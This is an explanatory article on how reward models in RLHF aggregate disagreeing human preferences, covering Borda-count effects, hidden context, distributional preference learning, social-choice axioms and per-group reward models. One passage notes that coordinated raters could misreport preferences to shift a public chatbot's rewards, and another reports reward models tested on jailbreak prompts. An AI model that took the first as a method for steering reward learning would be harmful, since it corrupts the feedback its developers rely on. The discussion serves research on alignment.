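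B is a defensible choice, since no doctor ranks it last and 40 doctors rank A last, but majority rule is defensible too. A developer who minimises the usual loss is rejecting majority rule, probably without knowing it. On this panel, minimising that loss would put A first only if more than two thirds of the doctors ranked the replies A, B, C.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences. If 21 of the 60 doctors who favour A pretended to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 119 and A would win. Annotators paid by the hour have little reason to do this, but an organised group rating a public chatbot might.

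### The choice of questions can change the winner

Suppose the developer asks the doctors to compare B and C less often than the other two pairs. B then gets fewer easy wins over C, and once that pair comes up less than a third as often as each of the others, A moves into first place, even though no doctor has changed their mind.

The choice of replies also matters. Without C, the panel prefers A to B. If the developer instead adds a near-copy of C that every doctor ranks just below the original, B's total rises to 240 and A's only to 180. In RLHF a language model writes most of the replies, so the kinds of replies it tends to write partly determine which one wins. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) cites work by Procaccia and colleagues (2025) showing that suitably reweighting the comparisons can protect the result against copies.

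### Choices don't show how much each group cares

The table gives two sets of values that would lead the doctors to make exactly the same choices.

| Reply | Majority cares more: the 60, the 40 | Average | Minority cares more: the 60, the 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 1 | 4.6 | 3, 1 | 2.2 |
| B | 2, 3 | 2.4 | 2, 7 | 4.0 |
| C | 1, 2 | 1.4 | 1, 6 | 3.0 |

A has the highest average in the first case and the lowest in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always recover the order of the average values, even with unlimited data. They also prove that training can produce the wrong order even when the majority chooses the reply with the higher average in every pair. This happens in the first case, where the fitted model puts B first.

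Their example is a chatbot that advises students on university applications. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose a paragraph about the grant is worth −1 to the 80% of users for whom it is irrelevant, and 50 to the 20% who learn from it how to pay for university. The paragraph is worth 9.2 on average, but four in five users choose the reply without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

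Pooling does recover the order of the average values when the hidden context shifts each reply's value by a random amount, independently and with the same spread for every reply. Passing moods might come close to this. The grant example doesn't, because the grant matters enormously to one group and hardly at all to the other.

Scores would reveal something about how strongly people feel, and Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary regression on people's values recovers the average. But this works only if the doctors share a scale. The researchers also warn that giving weight to intensity would give the most influence to the people with the most extreme preferences.

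### Learning a spread of values

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of values for each reply instead of a single number. In one version, each reply has a typical value μ and a spread σ, and

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. This is Thurstone's model with unequal variation, except that the spread now represents differences in context as well as one person's wavering. A second version estimates the probability of each of several evenly spaced values, so the distribution can have any shape.

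The first test of the method used artificial items numbered from 0 to 1. An item below 0.8 is always worth its number. An item above 0.8 is worth double its number in half of all contexts and nothing in the other half, so on average it is still worth its number. The Borda count nevertheless ranks an item at 0.9 level with one at 0.4. Ordinary training closely followed the Borda count, while the distributional method correctly gave the items above 0.8 a wide spread of possible values.

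A more realistic test used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The reward model isn't given the annotator's instruction, so combining the two sets creates hidden context. When the researchers trained the first version on helpfulness alone, differences between replies accounted for 89% of the variation in value, compared with 77% for harmlessness alone and only 53% for the combined data. A developer could therefore detect that some context was missing without being able to identify it.

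The researchers then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The cautious versions in the table score a reply using a value near the bottom of its range of possible scores, where only 1% of scores should be lower.

| Training data and method | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
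| Harmlessness only, standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, typical value and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, evenly spaced values | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning the spread did not help on its own. Both distributional models scored the harmful reply higher more often than the standard model did, and they improved only when the researchers gave the most weight to the worst context. That weighting makes sense when the worst context is an annotator checking for harm.

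Caution is harder to apply to the Pell Grant example. It means penalising the reply with the wider spread, but the formula contains only the sum of the two variances, so comparing the two replies with each other can't show whether including the paragraph or leaving it out is more divisive. Comparisons with other replies might help, but the answer would still depend on assumptions about the shape of the distributions.

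### Consistent judges can form an inconsistent group

Suppose the panel splits into three equal groups, with the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of the doctors prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Every doctor has a clear ranking, but the panel's majority choices form a cycle.

The pooled figures match those of the academic who kept changing her mind about where to meet a student, so the Bradley–Terry model again gives all three options the same value. But whichever reply the chatbot gives, two thirds of the panel would prefer a particular alternative.

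How often cycles occur depends on how people's rankings are distributed. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, cite a 2025 result by Liu, Long and colleagues that the probability of a cycle approaches certainty as the pool of annotators grows. That can't hold for every set of replies, because if judges ranked three replies completely at random, a very large panel would produce a cycle only about 9% of the time. Judges who tend to agree would produce fewer. With thousands of possible replies, a cycle is likely in at least one of the many groups of three, but this doesn't tell us how much cycles distort a typical comparison.

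### Can the data reveal what types of judge there are?

If each judge answers only one comparison, a developer cannot separate the groups afterwards without further assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), attributes this result to Qin and colleagues. Three very different panels show why it holds.

| Panel | Result for every pair | Of those who choose A over B, how many choose B over C |
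|---|---|---|
| Half rank A, B, C and half C, B, A | 50–50 | 100% |
| Half rank B, A, C and half C, A, B | 50–50 | None |
| Everyone is undecided | 50–50 | 50% |

B is the natural compromise for the first panel and A for the second, while the third panel has no disagreement to resolve. Even if a million judges each gave one answer, every pair would still split 50–50.

According to Raheja and Pochhi, identifying the types requires rankings of three or more replies. Such rankings would distinguish these panels. Two comparisons from each judge would also distinguish them, as the last column shows, if the developer records which judge gave each answer. With all three comparisons from each judge, the developer could reconstruct every ranking.

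That works neatly because the judges on the first two panels never make mistakes. Three replies can be ranked in six ways, and the frequencies of those rankings give five independent numbers. Three types of judge with Bradley–Terry noise would have eight unknowns, two gaps in value for each type and two for the group sizes. Even unlimited rankings of those three replies could not determine all eight, so the developer needs more replies, longer rankings or fewer types.

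Using several answers per judge also assumes that a judge stays the same type throughout, and that nothing except her type links her answers. The first assumption can fail because people change, as in the kidney studies, where participants' answers drifted over a period of days. The second can fail because of habits unrelated to values. If a judge always picks the left-hand reply, her answers are strongly linked, and an algorithm could wrongly classify her habit as a distinct set of values.

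### When everyone agrees and the reward model doesn't

Social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, evaluates voting rules by whether they meet basic requirements called axioms. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of them to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if every judge prefers one reply to another, the resulting ranking must place that reply higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's choices form a ranking, the resulting ranking must match it. Training on the first panel of doctors breaks the second requirement, because the majority's choices give the ranking A, B, C and training gives B, A, C.

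A reward model that can give any reply any value at least satisfies Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward model, which scores each reply by a weighted sum of its features, can violate it under the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide range of other losses.

Suppose the reward model's only inputs are how thorough and how warm a reply is. Three quarters of the judges value the two features equally. The rest prefer less thorough replies and don't care about warmth.

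| Reply | Thoroughness | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 0 | 0 |

The larger group ranks these replies X, Y, Z and the smaller group ranks them Z, Y, X. The best fit spaces the values evenly, giving thoroughness a weight of 0.76 and warmth a weight of zero. A fourth reply has 0.1 less thoroughness than Z and 0.2 more warmth. Both groups prefer it to Z, the larger one for its warmth and the smaller one for its brevity, but the fitted model ranks it below Z.

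The mistake can persist even after the judges compare the new reply with Z, as Ge and colleagues prove for a similar set-up with a near-copy of each reply. When two replies are nearly identical, the model's loss is almost the same whichever it puts first, so even a unanimous verdict has little influence, and the large disagreements determine the weights. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a limited budget. Disagreement stops the weights from growing, so they mainly fit the comparisons that are most common or involve the largest differences.

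Real reward models are more flexible than this, but Hollender and Kraiczy show that the learned reward can still contradict a unanimous verdict when it is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded weights. They also show that a linear model can agree with unanimous verdicts if the data contain comparisons of equal size, spread evenly in all directions, and some further assumptions hold, although majority consistency can fail even then.

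These proofs show that failures can occur, but not how often. Unanimity is also rare on a large panel, so Hollender and Kraiczy think the requirement matters most when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A reply could then do better on every principle and still get a lower reward.

Ge and colleagues offer an alternative that meets both requirements. Their rule scores each reply by how many rivals it beats by a majority. It then fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the highest-scoring reply that a linear model could place there, and never reverses a unanimous verdict. On the first panel, it would choose A if the features allowed. But the rule produces only an order, and RLHF also needs the sizes of the differences. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and say they weren't trying to outperform existing methods.

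### Would a more detailed reward model help?

A reward model converts each reply into a list of numbers, called a representation, and computes the reply's value from it, so two replies with the same representation must get the same value. Dong and colleagues prove that the model's avoidable error is the sum of embedding loss, which comes from treating different replies as identical, and agreement cost, which comes from pooled preferences that no single set of values can fit.

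In the panel with the three-way cycle, two thirds of the doctors prefer C to A, but a model can't learn this if its representation doesn't distinguish the two. The cycle also disappears, because A beats B as often as B beats C, and these results cancel when A and C are treated as the same reply. All the error is then embedding loss. A representation that separates the three replies removes this loss, but the cycle reappears and all the error becomes agreement cost.

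Dong and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, including joke ratings and sushi rankings. As the representation became more detailed, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose. They report that total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, and conclude that richer representations can hurt.

The cycles alone can't explain that last finding. If a representation only adds detail, the best possible fit can't get worse, because the model doesn't have to use the added detail. In the example with the three groups, the total error is the same with either representation. The increase presumably comes from how the researchers fitted or restricted the rewards. Their decomposition still supports the narrower conclusion that improving a reward model's understanding of the text will not remove the doctors' disagreement.

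### Does standard training work well enough?

When judges agree, every reasonable voting rule gives the same result, and much of what annotators judge is uncontroversial. Physicians in HealthBench gave the same answer in more than three quarters of cases. This is probably the best defence of ordinary pooling, although it does little to justify pooling on questions that divide people.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer a more technical defence. As Dong and colleagues summarise it, RLHF does satisfy majority consistency if a single person judges each pair, which is a realistic assumption for many datasets. But if the "majority" for a pair is then one person's answer, the requirement is much easier to meet. A reply that has won its only comparison with each rival also has the most wins, so it must rank first by Borda count too.

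Suppose the developer asks a different doctor, chosen at random from the first panel, about each of the three pairs. The three answers rank A first 36% of the time and B first 40% of the time, and form a cycle the remaining 24%. Training fits the reward model to whatever answers the doctors give, but those answers often don't reflect what most of the panel thinks.

### A model for each judge or group

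Another response is to stop pooling and fit a separate model to each judge. The researchers in the kidney studies could do this because each person had given hundreds of answers. Annotators who judge a few dozen replies don't provide enough data, so a developer may instead group similar judges and fit one model to each group.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm of this kind. For each value, such as safety or comfort, it learns a measure of how well an action serves that value. All groups share these measures, but each group has its own weights on the values. The algorithm assigns each judge to the group whose weights best match her answers, refits the measures and weights, and repeats. It also learns a way of behaving for each group. Judges must say which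 of two courses of action they prefer overall and which better serves each value, so they answer more questions than usual.

| Simulation | Judges | True sets of weights | Groups found in ten runs | Held-out preferences matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting | 15 | 5 | 4 or 5 | 97% |
| Driving | 28 | 14 | 4 to 6 | 91% |

The driving result shows that a few groups can predict people's judgements well without matching the types that really exist. Good predictions may be all a developer needs, but it would be a mistake to assume that the groups are the real types of judge. The judges were also all simulated, and their judgements followed the kind of weighted sum that the algorithm assumes.

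The method also assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much weight they give it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite medicine as a real field with such a consensus. But two of the three psychiatrists who scored mental health replies disagreed about what respecting professional boundaries required.

Some apparent disagreement comes from hidden context and can be resolved without dividing the judges into groups. If the university chatbot were given a student's family income, a single reward model could learn to favor mentioning the Pell Grant to students who need it. This works because the two kinds of student want different things for themselves, so it wouldn't work for doctors who disagree about how to answer the same patient.

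### What remains a decision

Even if the developer had solved every inference problem and knew how all 100 doctors on the first panel ranked the replies, those rankings would still not determine which reply to choose.

| Rule | Reply chosen |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | A |
| Most wins in total, as in standard training | B |
| Avoid every doctor's last choice | B |
| Highest average value | A or B, depending on how much each group cares |
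| A separate model for each group | A for one group, B for the other |

More data could settle the fourth row if the doctors' values were on a common scale, but it can't determine which row the developer should use. Ge and colleagues trace the standard approach to a tradition that treats people's answers as noisy estimates of one truth. Pooling such estimates cancels errors, which suits a panel judging whether a patient has meningitis. But there may be no error to cancel when doctors disagree because they have different priorities.

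When each person can get a different reply, training a separate reward model for each group of judges postpones the choice between the groups' judgements, but someone must still decide which model to use for a new user who was never a judge. When everyone shares one outcome, such as which of two patients gets the only available kidney, groups that disagree can't each get the outcome they prefer.

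The developer also decides who is on the panel. With 70 doctors in the first group instead of 60, standard training would have put A first. All 100 judges are doctors, so their 300 answers contain no information about which reply patients would have chosen.
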